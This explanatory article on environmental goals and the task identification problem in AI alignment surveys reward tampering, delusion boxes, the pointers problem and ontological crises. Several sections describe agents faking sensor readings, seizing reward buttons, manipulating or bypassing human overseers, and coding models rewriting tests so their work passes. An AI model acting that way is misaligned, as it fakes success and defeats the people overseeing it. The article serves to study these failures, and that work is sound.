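# Environmental Goals and the Task Identification Problem in AI Alignment

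## Goals about the world and goals about sensations

An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world outside the agent, such as an apricot being on a plate or a certain person getting lunch today. A sensory goal is a goal about the agent's inputs, such as a camera image that looks like an apricot. The distinction matters in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. People who give a machine a task almost always care about the world, but common training methods shape the machine's behavior through its inputs. Under ordinary conditions, the machine gets the right inputs when the world is in the right state. A machine that becomes good enough at changing its surroundings can produce those inputs without bringing about that state.

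The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who wrote about the problem on Arbital, a wiki that has since closed. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky imagined teaching an AI what a strawberry is by showing it examples through a webcam. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean something that causes the image. An AI that takes the word to mean the arrangement of pixels could meet its goal by holding a picture up to the webcam. A related Arbital page, *Environmental goals*, describes the general problem under the name now used for it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed "generalizable environmental goals" among eight research topics for MIRI. It cites earlier attempts by Daniel Dewey in 2011 and Bill Hibbard in 2012 to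 design agents that value states of the world directly.

### Agents, models and causes

Most work on the subject starts by modeling an agent's interaction with the world as a loop. At each step the agent receives a percept, or input, and outputs an action. The action changes the world, which then produces the next percept. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives a camera image of the carpet, turns left, and receives an image of the skirting board.

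In reinforcement learning, one of the agent's inputs is a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it over time. A program learning a video game, for example, might get the game's score as its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which is the number that actually arrives, from the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers have in mind. Its running example is a grid on which an agent pushes objects around and receives a reward equal to the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Two diamonds and one rock should give a reward of 1, but the observed reward depends on whatever does the counting.

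A utility function also assigns numbers, but to whatever the agent is supposed to value. For the goal of getting someone lunch, it could assign 1 to every state of the world in which that person has eaten and 0 to every other state. Taylor and colleagues use "utility function" for objectives that refer to elements of the agent's world model, and "reward" for a number among the agent's percepts. Some authors instead define utility over the agent's history of inputs, so an agent with a utility function can still have a purely sensory goal.

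An agent's world model is its internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. A delivery robot's model might contain a map of the building and the prediction that a door opens when the robot pushes it. Many quantities in the model are latent variables, which the agent infers from percepts and never observes directly. Whether a patient has an infection is a latent variable for a doctor, who sees only symptoms and test results.

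A causal graph connects such quantities with arrows from each cause to its effect. For the patient, the graph might be infection → fever → thermometer reading. The infection is upstream, and the reading is downstream. An antibiotic acts on the infection and so changes the fever and the reading too. Holding the thermometer against a lamp also changes the reading, but does nothing for the patient. Everitt and colleagues use these graphs to work out an agent's incentives. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to the reward. If the reward depends on the thermometer reading, the infection may lie on such a path, but so does the reading itself.

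### The apricot and the button

Yudkowsky's example in *Environmental goals* has the same structure. The designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera in the room and a reward signal from a human observer, who presses a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. This arrangement works as long as the button press coincides with a real apricot, because learning to turn the reward from 0 to 1 is then the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate.

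The apricot leads to the reward through a chain of causes, though. The observer sees the apricot and presses a button, which sends an electrical signal that the agent registers as a reward. Yudkowsky gives four ways the reward can become disconnected from the apricot, each of which interferes with this chain at some point.

- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer.
- The agent gets control of the physical button.
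- The agent changes the relation between the button and its own percept, for instance by rewiring the circuit so that an idle button registers as a pressed one.
- The agent takes over the sensory reward channel itself and writes in the value it likes.

These methods require quite different abilities. Making a fake takes some craft, reaching the button takes an arm or someone's help, and the last two take access to wiring or software. Yudkowsky counts them as a single problem because in each case the designers defined or trained the agent to bring about a percept, and the percept is not what they wanted. They meant the only effective way to get the reward to involve a real apricot, but a more capable agent has other ways to get it.

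Everitt and colleagues call this kind of interference reward tampering, and they distinguish tampering with the reward function (the program that computes the reward) from tampering with its inputs. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reward function still works as programmed, but its input about the car's location is now wrong. They also distinguish tampering from the broader practice of gaming a badly written reward function, where an agent collects unintended reward without interfering with the system that delivers it.

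### A toy problem, with numbers

Yudkowsky also reduced the apricot to a formal problem small enough to run on a computer, and marked it as untested. It has four ingredients:

- E1, E2 and so on up to En are latent variables that describe the environment. E1 is the goal, and equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 when there is none.
- S is the agent's main percept, a complicated function of the environment. It stands for the video camera.
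- A is the agent's action, which helps to determine the environment at the next step.
- R is the reward channel, a simple percept that depends on the environment and the action.

In an initial training phase, the designers clamp A to a narrow range. If the action is a list of numbers, for example, they might clip each number to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range the agent can affect only some of the environment's variables, including E1. The others stay at zero, and as long as they do, R equals E1. Later the designers lift the clamp. Some nonzero values of the other variables now produce reward even though E1 is 0, and the agent can get reward this way more easily than it could with apricots.

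Suppose the observer watches the plate on a screen, and E2 equals 1 when a printed picture of an apricot hangs in front of the camera. During training the agent's arm cannot reach the camera, so E2 is always 0. The agent can only try to place an apricot, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, the designers record about 600 cases in which E1 and R are both 1, about 400 in which both are 0, and none in which they differ.

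Now compare two agents that might come out of this training. One chooses whatever action has the highest expected R, the other whatever action has the highest expected E1. While the clamp is on they place apricots equally often and equally well. Their records are identical, and so would be the results of any further test under the same clamp. Once the clamp is off, the arm can reach the camera, and each agent has a choice:

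| Action | Chance of reward (R = 1) | Chance of a real apricot (E1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Place an apricot | 60% | 60% |
| Hang up the picture | 95% | 0% |

The R-maximizer switches to the picture. Over the next 1,000 attempts, its reward rises from about 600 to about 950, while the number of apricots it places falls from about 600 to zero. The E1-maximizer keeps placing apricots. An operator who monitored only the reward would conclude that the R-maximizer had improved and the E1-maximizer had stalled.

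The E1-maximizer differs from the R-maximizer in the quantity by which it ranks its plans. It sees the plate only through the same camera, and a good plastic apricot could deceive it. But before it acts, its world model predicts that hanging up the picture would produce a camera image of an apricot and leave the plate empty, so that plan scores 0 on E1, however convincing the image. The E1-maximizer uses its percepts as evidence about the apricot, whereas the R-maximizer tries to maximize one of its percepts.

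Even a cautious learner cannot work out from its training records which goal its designers meant, because each record is equally probable whether the goal is R or E1. After a million apricots, the learner still gives the two readings the same odds it gave them at the start. Suppose it assigns probability p to the goal being R and picks the action with the highest expected score. Placing an apricot then has an expected score of 0.60 on either reading, and the picture has an expected score of 0.95 × p. The learner therefore chooses the picture if p exceeds about 0.63, and its training does not change p.

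Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue for a general version of this. They analyze an idealized formal agent that learns about its goal from observations, and find that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. An agent that receives a large reward may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased its designers, and no observation can refute that conclusion. Hanging up the picture as a test does not settle the matter, since the reward still arrives. They claim only that the agent *may* conclude this. How likely a given learner is to do so depends on its starting assumptions, as p did above.

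Yudkowsky expected that an agent trained with the methods of the time would first learn to get R by producing apricots and then, in the later phase, learn to get R by the easier means. That seems right if training continues after the clamp comes off, because sooner or later the agent will try the picture and get R, and training will reinforce this. If training stops while the clamp is still on, the prediction is much less secure. Training on reward does not by itself make a system aim at reward, and the finished system might pursue reward, apricots, or round orange things near the camera, all of which fit the data.

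*MONA* (2025) describes a working implementation of a problem related to Yudkowsky's toy problem. It is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, adapted from an earlier example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent must push a block into a hole while a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers intend the agent to deliver one block, but an agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera keeps the episode running and can deliver more. The agent can block the camera from the start, so the grid world captures the incentive to tamper but not the part of Yudkowsky's problem where behavior looks fine until the agent's range of action grows.

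### Why more sensors only postpone the failure

The natural fix is to make the reward harder to fake. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that should put food in a room. Its trainers could put objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or station a person in the room with a button. Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. The training data do not distinguish making this object from making a sandwich. Better sensors would rule out that object, but Taylor and colleagues think that adding sensors is unlikely to scale to highly capable systems.

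In the apricot example, suppose that reward now requires several sensors to agree, that a real apricot satisfies all of them, and that the agent can fool each one independently 95% of the time. With three sensors, a fake earns reward about 86% of the time, which still beats the 60% for honest placing. The designers need ten sensors to push the fake just below 60%. If the agent improves and fools each sensor 99% of the time, the fake works against ten sensors about 90% of the time, and the designers need 51 to bring it below 60% again. Adding sensors raises the level of skill at which the R-maximizer switches to faking, but it still chooses between the two options by comparing how likely each is to earn reward.

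The same problem applies to human overseers. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* considers adding another person who watches for fakes and overrides the button, but notes that the AI could model that person too, and then manipulate or bypass them.

Even this arithmetic is too optimistic, because it assumes that the agent has to fool the sensors one by one. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau dropped that assumption in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which describes a delusion box, a hypothetical device that sits between the world and the agent and lets the agent choose its own percepts. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation, and the box, which applies a function to that observation before the agent receives it. The agent's action also has two parts, an ordinary action on the inner environment and a program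 for the box to run. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. Since every camera, scale and button reports through the box, adding another sensor makes no difference to an agent that can program the box.

Ring and Orseau then worked out which agents would use the box. The agents differ in what they value, but all are variants of AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a learner that no real computer could run.

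The reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box to set its reward permanently to the maximum of 1. It does not need to be sure that the box exists. If r is the reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For an agent that earns 0.60 by placing apricots, this threshold is about 71%. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued similarly that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

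Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also uses the box, which is more surprising because this agent has no reward channel. It has a goal that it can achieve only once, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. The goal is a function of the agent's observations, so the box can supply the observations that count as success. Even a small probability that the box exists can be enough for the agent to use it. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions and the box can produce a satisfying series of four observations, the agent turns to the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 64 to the box's existence. Removing the reward button therefore does not solve the problem, because an agent that seeks the sight of an apricot can use the box just as an agent that seeks a signal about one can.

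A third agent values correct predictions of its own inputs, and it programs the box to give it monotonous inputs. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which values learning about its environment, has reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it can learn nothing about the world from the box. This exception is of limited use to anyone who wants an agent to achieve a particular outcome in the world.

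Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, which they say fall short of rigorous theorems in places. However, Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less incentive to corrupt its observations when its reward function uses the same ones, because it would lose information it may need. This deterrent is absent if the reward function has a separate feed. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner avoids the loss by overwriting the reward and leaving the rest of its input intact.

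An agent with a goal over E1 would have no use for the box. Its world model predicts that programming the box would not change what is on the plate, so the box would block its view of the room without raising its score. This assumes that the agent's model contains something that corresponds to an apricot on a plate, and that the designers managed to define the goal in terms of it.

### Greater ability should serve the goal

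Yudkowsky's condition for a solution is that when the agent gains new options, it should use them to bring about E1 more effectively. Suppose lifting the clamp also improves the robot's grip, so it can place an apricot 85% of the time. The E1-maximizer now places 85 apricots in 100 attempts, up from 60. The R-maximizer could do the same, but the picture still produces R 95% of the time, so the agent uses the picture and its apricots fall from 60 to zero.

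MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, illustrates the condition with a sandwich-making robot. The hope is that the robot keeps getting better at making sandwiches as it becomes more capable, and never reaches a point at which seizing the reward button becomes the better plan. Taylor and colleagues add that a method should count as unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system does not know some discoverable fact or has not yet thought of some strategy. By that standard, neither the clamp nor a camera that the robot has not yet learned to reach is a solution.

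The condition also excludes some ways of appearing to succeed. If designers froze the agent's learning at the end of the clamped phase, it would keep placing apricots at its old rate and make no use of its better grip, so Yudkowsky requires that its success at E1 rise. A subtler false success could occur in a simulation where some part of the camera image always matches the apricot, whatever the agent does. An agent trained there could learn to pursue the image and still pass every test. Yudkowsky therefore wants the agent to be able, at some point in training, to interfere with S as well, for example by placing a television screen in front of the camera. The shorter challenge in Yudkowsky's strawberry page similarly requires a learner that can spoof its own senses but pursues the real object anyway. If an agent could not spoof its senses, the fact that it didn't would be no evidence about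 its goal.

Proposed ways to meet the condition include utility functions over states of the agent's world model and rewards that depend on its beliefs about the world.

### Automatic graders

Much of the training of language models now has the same structure as the apricot problem. Developers have the model attempt a task, run a program that scores the attempt, and adjust the model toward attempts that score well. The scoring program, or grader, plays the same role as the observer and the button.

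*Thinking in 360°* (2025) describes a simple grader used to train a model to search for things in the scene around it. The model earns 0.5 if its submitted answer meets a completion condition and another 0.5 if its response is correctly formatted, with the reasoning and the answer each inside the proper tags. A correctly formatted response that looks in the wrong direction therefore earns half of this basic reward. One version of the task adds a reward for ending close to the target. Rewarding format and partial progress is common practice and makes learning easier, but it also makes the total score a proxy for what the researchers want, as the button press was.

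Programming tasks fit Yudkowsky's variables even more closely. E1 is working software, which the developers want, and R is the grader's report of whether the software passes a set of tests. A model that can only submit a function for testing has few ways to influence R other than writing decent code, although it may find a gap in the tests. This restriction serves as the clamp. If the same model has a command line and permission to edit files, it may be able to rewrite the tests or the program that reads their results. Reward hacking of this kind has occurred in practice.

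The parallel is imperfect because the model often never receives its score as input. In the apricot story, the reward is a percept, a part of the agent's input that the agent could come to seek. A language model's score may go only to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the model's parameters. Such a model could still learn to satisfy the grader, because training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether or not the model represents the score internally. It could also acquire the goal of producing working software.

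## Defining a goal over a world the agent models only partly

Designers have to express an environmental goal in terms of something the system represents. In the apricot problem, Yudkowsky supplied a variable for an apricot on a plate. Designers of a real system would have to find the right variable in the system's model, which is hard for three reasons. The model leaves things out, so it may treat two situations as the same when the designers value them very differently. Much of what people care about is a latent variable in human world models, and the system's model may contain nothing that matches it. And a system that keeps learning may replace its model with one that lacks the old variables.

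### Coarse models and wrong choices

Decision theorists encountered the problem of incomplete models early. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage proposed axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. A person who obeys them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Taken strictly, the theory requires people to list every relevant possibility in advance and settle on a plan for all of them. Savage used the proverb "Look before you leap" for this approach and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for its opposite, in a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

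Savage thought it would be utterly ridiculous to look ahead at everything, since a person would have to plan a whole life in a single decision. He held that his decision theory was valid only in a "small world", which Binmore explains in *Making decisions in large worlds* is one where it is always feasible to consider the consequences of a decision before making it. To construct a small world, a person groups many detailed states of the world into a few coarse ones. An outcome in the small world, such as "the patient gets lunch", is then a gamble whose result depends on details the model omits.

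Those details can reverse a decision. Suppose a hospital robot orders a patient's lunch from one of two kitchens. Its model contains two outcomes, lunch with a utility of 1 and no lunch with a utility of 0. The north kitchen delivers 90% of the time and the south kitchen 80%, so the robot orders from the north. But the patient is allergic to nuts, which the robot's model does not represent. Half of the north kitchen's meals contain nuts, and none of the south kitchen's do. If the designers would give a meal with nuts a utility of −5, the robot has chosen the wrong kitchen:

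| Kitchen | Expected utility, coarse model | Expected utility, finer model |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.90 | 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × (−5) = −1.80 |
| South | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A model that leaves out the nuts can still rank the kitchens correctly. If 10% of the meals from each kitchen contained nuts, the designers could set the utility of lunch to its average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and the coarse model would correctly score the kitchens at 0.36 and 0.32. Mistakes arise when the omitted detail depends on the action. In the example, a lunch from the north kitchen is worth −2 on average and one from the south kitchen is worth 1, so no single utility for "lunch" is right for both. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) makes the general point that Savage's axioms justify maximizing expected utility when a model includes every uncertainty explicitly,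 but do not by themselves justify it in a small world.

The robot in this example has an environmental goal and tampers with nothing, but it still harms the patient because it pursues lunch as its model represents it. Similarly, an E1-maximizer whose model does not distinguish wax apricots from real ones will put wax ones on the plate if they are easier to get. More capable agents have more options, and each new option is another chance for the agent's choice to affect a detail the model omits. Designers can add details such as nuts to the model, but only if they have thought of them.

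### The pointers problem

Even a very detailed model would not help designers who could not tell which part of it their goal was about. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that identifying that part is hard even in principle. For the sake of argument, he treats a human as an ideal reasoner who has a causal graph of the world and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. The person maximizes E[u(X)], where X is the set of all variables in the person's model and u is the utility function.

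Wentworth starts from the premise that people value states of the world, not their own estimates of those states. He imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. The person does not notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In other worlds the killing makes the news, and the person ranks those low. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. It would then have learned what raises the person's estimate of u, when the person wanted u itself to be high.

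The next premise is that the states people value are latent variables in their models. People care about trees, cars and whether their friends are happy. Better instruments would not make all of this observable, because a grimace can look the same as a smile. Wentworth adds that people value some things they never estimate. Someone can care about the happiness of a stranger they never meet or think about, much as a computer program can define a quantity without calculating it.

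The last premise is that the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to a human latent variable. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing the person that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy this wish, but if there are no ghosts, a helpful AI has nothing to make happy. Trees are an easier case, because a machine with a very different model could still discover that examining one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth later developed this idea into a theory of natural latents.

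Wentworth derives a dilemma from these premises. An AI that adopts the human's model inherits the human's mistakes and may predict badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the inputs to the human's utility function. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means. At the time, Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment for every approach except pure imitation of humans.

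Two natural alternatives have the same problem. The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results, but to answer well, they would have to use their own models to predict how each action affects the things they value. A premodern philosopher, for example, could not evaluate a plan involving genetic engineering, because their model of the world would not include it. The AI could also infer values from behavior. But people act on their estimates, so their behavior reflects any errors in those estimates, and it gives no information about how much they value things they cannot affect.

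The first two premises seem hard to deny. How often the third holds is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by concept. A system that learned from human writing may share most everyday concepts with people, but sharing a concept does not make it the system's goal.

### Ghosts, depression and deference

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought readers were treating several problems as one. Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) attributes to Wentworth mainly the problem of ontology mismatch, in which a person and an AI divide the world into different things. A second problem is that people cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean to evaluate them better. A third is how to use a small amount of information to direct a system toward human values that nobody can write out in full.

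Demski also discusses identifiability, which is whether the available data could ever single out the right answer. Savage's theory recovers a person's utilities from their choices, but it requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that make no sense. Real choices reveal only a tiny fraction of these preferences. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that favoring simple explanations does not fix this. The simplest account that fits a person's behavior may even have their values reversed.

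Demski points out that the ghost example is less of a problem than it looks, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. A person's beliefs may also already determine how they would react to learning that ghosts don't exist, and an AI could take this into account. Demski therefore gives a harder example, in which nearly everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and people explain honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives by what the ghosts want. If members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all, some or none of these rules, and they would not trust their own first reaction. An AI that predicted this reaction perfectly would still not know what the community would endorse after careful thought.

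Depression is a more realistic example. Many psychologists think that it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a hidden condition that produces the symptoms. Demski imagines an AI that understands all these links and has no separate variable for depression, helping people who can only think of it as a hidden condition. The AI should not aim to convince people that their depression is gone, nor should it fall back on their cruder model, since it would lose the better understanding that makes it useful.

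Demski credits Wentworth with the idea of translating between the two models as faithfully as possible, but objects that even the best translation might be poor. He suggests taking the perspective of the person being helped, who can believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression without understanding how it makes them. Suppose a patient thinks her own judgment of whether she is depressed is right 70% of the time, and a certain psychiatrist's is right 90% of the time. She has good reason to defer to the psychiatrist, even if she doesn't understand his theory of depression. Demski proposes that an AI should likewise use models that people believe track what they care about.

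The patient has to believe that the estimates match the truth, not just her own opinion, because an AI that aimed to agree with her could succeed by changing her mind. Demski's proposal has the advantage of not requiring a shared ontology. Its weakness is that people can be wrong about whom to trust, and a capable AI could influence their beliefs about it. Demski lists manipulation as a further problem that could remain even if the others were solved, since a system that serves human values may be able to change them more easily than it can satisfy them.

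### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy asked when an agent could learn to pursue something it does not perceive. One of her examples is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone's life in Africa, though she may never see the result.

Kosoy shows that learning can be impossible when the reward depends on a hidden state of the environment. In her example, the environment starts in a state with reward ½, and after that it is always in either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state, and under the other hypothesis the effects are swapped. The agent gets the same observation whatever happens, so it can never find out which hypothesis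 is true. If it considers them equally likely, it expects a reward of ½ at every step, whatever it does. An agent that knew the truth would get 1 at every step after the first. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the expected total is 5 for the agent that doesn't know the truth and 9.5 for the one that does.

Kosoy argues that the good and bad states in this example differ only in their labels. Kosoy compares rewarding the good state to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition affect nothing. By contrast, someone could check whether the people Alice wants to help are alive and well.

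Her solution is to attach rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all the observations that could follow from every possible course of action. If two hidden states lead to the same probabilities, they count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states. It has to be continuous, and it has to satisfy

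R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1 − p)R(θ′),

where θ and θ′ are instrumental states and p is a probability. The left side is the reward of a state that no experiment can tell apart from a lottery between θ and θ′. The right side is the expected reward of that lottery. If the two sides differed, the reward would again depend on something undetectable.

Kosoy proves that every such reward function corresponds to an experiment. The experiment is a way of acting that eventually stops, together with a score for each record it might produce. The average score equals the reward of the state the world was in when the experiment began. The agent can therefore estimate its reward without a reward signal, although running the experiment may have drawbacks.

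She illustrates this with an agent that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. The agent uses levers on the outside to shape scrap metal inside, and it can open a shutter to look in. But opening the shutter makes the machinery inside move chaotically, which ruins whatever the agent has made. The agent does best by looking occasionally to learn how the levers work and otherwise keeping the shutter closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips. An agent that valued seeing paperclips would have to open the shutter to get what it wants.

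Kosoy also shows that agents can learn such goals when they can see which state they are in but do not know how good that state is. For instance, a robot sorting balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. The robot's average loss per step, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, shrinks toward zero as the robot gives more weight to the future. This holds if its experiments take a limited time on average and it cannot make irreversible mistakes.

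This approach gives environmental goals a precise meaning, but it excludes some that designers might want. If an agent locks itself permanently inside a perfect delusion box, it can no longer run any experiment that distinguishes a plate with an apricot from an empty plate, so the two situations must have the same reward. Kosoy discusses a similar difficulty with a bodyguard robot that could save a person by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives no observations after it is destroyed, its reward cannot depend on whether the person survives. She suggests that an outside advisor might help the agent handle such cases, but leaves the proof to future work.

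### The diamond maximizer and ontological crises

An agent's learning can make a clearly defined goal ill-defined. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer problem, from Arbital, isolates this difficulty. The problem is to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. Diamond is a much simpler goal than human happiness because it consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

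Suppose the programmers write this goal for a model whose basic objects are atoms, with carbon as one type. The agent then discovers nuclear physics and switches to a model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal refers to basic objects of the type "carbon", and the new model has none. A chemist would look for nuclei with six protons, but the agent needs a rule that leads it to this answer, and it would need the rule again if a later theory did away with protons. The switch also raises new questions, such as whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, given that carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. This is an example of what Yudkowsky calls ontology identification, the general problem of finding the intended things in whatever model the agent comes to have.

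In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a mathematical method for handling what he calls ontological crises. Such a crisis occurs when an agent changes its ontology and its original goal may no longer have a clear meaning in the new one. He notes that a sensory goal would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible percepts stays the same, but he wants a method that works for environmental goals.

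De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another for every action, and the probability of each sensor reading in every state. To carry a utility function from the old model to the new one, he looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

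U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t.

Finding φ is the difficult part. De Blanc also introduces a map in the opposite direction and chooses the two maps together so that each model can approximate the other. He takes a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He does the same in the other direction, and also compares the sensor readings that the models predict. He adds up the mismatches using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, without using the names of the states, and runs a program to search for the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

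In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The middle location of the new corridor mapped to the second and third locations of the old one with probability about 0.50 each. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other location 0, as one would hope.

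This test is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so its sensor readings alone nearly determine what the goal should map to. Suppose instead that the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, which looks the same to the agent as the third. De Blanc's map gives the new second location a utility of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5. Whether this is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second location. If the purpose was to be one step from the left end, the middle location should have a utility of 0.

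De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes others will improve it. But better search methods would not remove the doubt about the middle location. A smaller case makes this easier to see.

### Half a tank of water

Suppose a robot looks after a household's water tank. Its old model has two states, "full" with a utility of 1 and "empty" with a utility of 0. The robot then learns that the tank can also be half full. Suppose the matching procedure maps "half" to "full" with probability 0.5 and to "empty" with probability 0.5, and maps the other two states to themselves. The new utilities are:

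- full: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- half: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- empty: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

The robot now has to choose between a plan that certainly leaves the tank half full and a plan that fills it with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it empty. The first plan scores 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the robot chooses the second.

If the family only needs drinking water for the night, half a tank is as good as a full one, and the robot has exposed them to a 40% chance of having none. If they need a full tank to run a sprinkler, half a tank is useless and the gamble is correct. Both families would have written the same utility function for the old model, since it had no "half" state. The procedure gives half a tank a value of 0.5 in both cases, because it uses only the tank's behavior and the sensor readings. Matching the dynamics can identify which old states a new state resembles, but not why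 people valued those old states.

A second difficulty is that two old states can behave in the same way. Suppose a museum robot's old model contains an original painting and a perfect copy, which look alike and respond alike to everything the robot can do. If φ matches the new states to these two correctly, a map that swaps the original and the copy has the same total mismatch. De Blanc's criterion therefore doesn't favor either map, though only φ preserves the owner's goal.

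Kosoy's theory would handle these cases differently. The original and the copy would be a single instrumental state for the robot, so it could not value one above the other. The rule for lotteries would not force a half-full tank to be worth 0.5, because experiments can distinguish it from a coin flip between "full" and "empty". The half-full tank always supplies half a tank of water, while the coin flip supplies either a full tank or nothing. For related reasons, Kosoy doubts that de Blanc's method generally produces an instrumental reward function.

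Kosoy's own reward functions never face an ontological crisis, because they depend only on observations, which every model of the environment predicts. But designers would still have to specify such a function, and people do not usually think of water or diamonds in terms of the probabilities of all future observations. Kosoy considers starting with a reward defined in one familiar ontology and choosing its simplest extension to all the others. She leaves open whether this would work. The simplest extension could also assign the wrong value to half a tank.

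### What a capable agent must know about its world

All of this assumes that the agent has a world model. Many AI systems learn to act without anyone building a model into them, and such a system might have learned only a large set of habits. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, because an observer can reconstruct the workings of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

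Their environments have a finite number of states, with fixed probabilities for what each action does and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one". The number of steps in such a sequence is the depth of the goal, n. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent: with δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often. For any transition with true probability P, the observer's estimate is then off by at most

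√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. With a failure rate of 50%, the bound at depth 51 rises only to about 0.14.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a door opens when the agent pushes it. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can start with action a and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or it can start with action b and have the door open more than k times. The agent's first action shows which result its policy treats as more likely. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent chooses b for every k up to 6 and a from 7 upward, so the observer can estimate the probability at around 0.7. More pushes give a finer estimate. In experiments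 with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act optimally even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also state that their theorem shows that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

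The assumption that the agent sees the full state is a serious restriction for environmental goals, because most of the quantities people care about are latent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent.

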